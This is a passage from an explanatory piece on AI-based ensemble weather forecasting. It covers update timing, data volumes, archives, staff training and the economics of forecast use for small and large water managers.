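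*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest change in timing. Global forecasting systems traditionally start a new forecast every six hours, and the latest full estimate of the atmosphere's state is 6 to 12 hours old by the time anyone can use it. Google's model adds satellite images about an hour old, so it can produce 64 new ensemble members every hour, or 1,536 a day. This improves forecasts, especially for rain, at the short lead times when barrier operators and road managers are most likely to be making decisions.

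The trade-off between detail and number of ensemble members is therefore much less severe, but it remains. ECMWF's AI ensemble is still coarser than its physics-based one. WeatherNext 3 nearly closes that gap for surface weather, but Rasp and colleagues had to train a larger model in several stages to do it. Some of the savings that agencies publish also leave out training, as TechSpot reported of NOAA's energy figures. The Royal Statistical Society's *Artificial Intelligence in weather forecasting* (2025) describes the trade as a one-off use of computing for training in return for daily runs that need very little, which favours centres that run a model thousands of times.

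AI forecasting has not removed the cost of observing the atmosphere. ECMWF's AI ensemble gets its starting conditions from the physics-based system, and WeatherNext 3 uses these conditions alongside satellite images. A country could run its own AI ensemble on a few chips, but it would still depend on the satellites, weather stations and supercomputers that produce the starting conditions.

### Data, staff and software

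As computing gets cheaper, other costs become a larger share of the total, including the cost of handling data, whose volume grows with every ensemble member. On the NSF Unidata feed, one run of NOAA's single AI forecast takes up about 5.4 gigabytes. If each of the 31 ensemble members were that large, an ensemble run would take up about 167 gigabytes, and four runs a day about 670. The feed instead carries only the ensemble's mean and standard deviation, which take up 8.7 gigabytes a run.

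Reducing an ensemble forecast to two numbers removes the complete scenarios that reservoir managers need and the tail of the distribution that matters for rare events. A centre that does this after producing 1,000 members has computed detail that its users never see. It would do better to calculate the probabilities users need, such as the chance of exceeding each of several thresholds, before deleting the members.

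Forecast archives need storage and upkeep for years. ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) describes an archive that has collected ensemble forecasts from 13 weather centres since 2006. Its staff have to check each delivery, keep descriptions consistent and adapt to changing models and formats. Users depend on archives like this to test calibration and to see whether a forecast would have changed their decisions.

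Staff have to learn new methods too. According to Mylne, the Met Office prepared for its planned move to ensembles alone with a two-year programme, from 2022 to 2024, that produced a new forecasting process, training materials for all staff and new display tools. It also reviewed which of its products could make better use of ensembles. Mylne is enthusiastic about AI ensembles but warns against dropping the physics-based ones too quickly, and says that how to manage the data from much larger ensembles is still an open question.

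Users face similar work on a smaller scale. ECMWF's *From question to forecast* (2026) acknowledges that many people struggle to find and use the right dataset, even though more data are available than ever, and explores whether AI agents can help. An agent that could fetch an ensemble, apply the user's cost function and report the action with the lowest expected cost would remove much of the effort that Blackwell's theorem ignores, but someone would still have to supply the costs.

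For a small user, this effort can cost more than the forecasts save. Suppose a farm has a sluice gate that costs 200 to close and prevents a loss of 10,000. Its cost–loss ratio is 0.02, the same as the barrier's, and the forecasts have the same relative economic value of 0.78. But the saving is only 76 a day, or about 28,000 a year. If the forecast were free but an analyst and software cost 100,000 a year, the farm would lose money by using it. A water authority with 50 such gates, sharing the same analyst and software, would save about 1.4 million a year, far more than the 100,000 it would spend.
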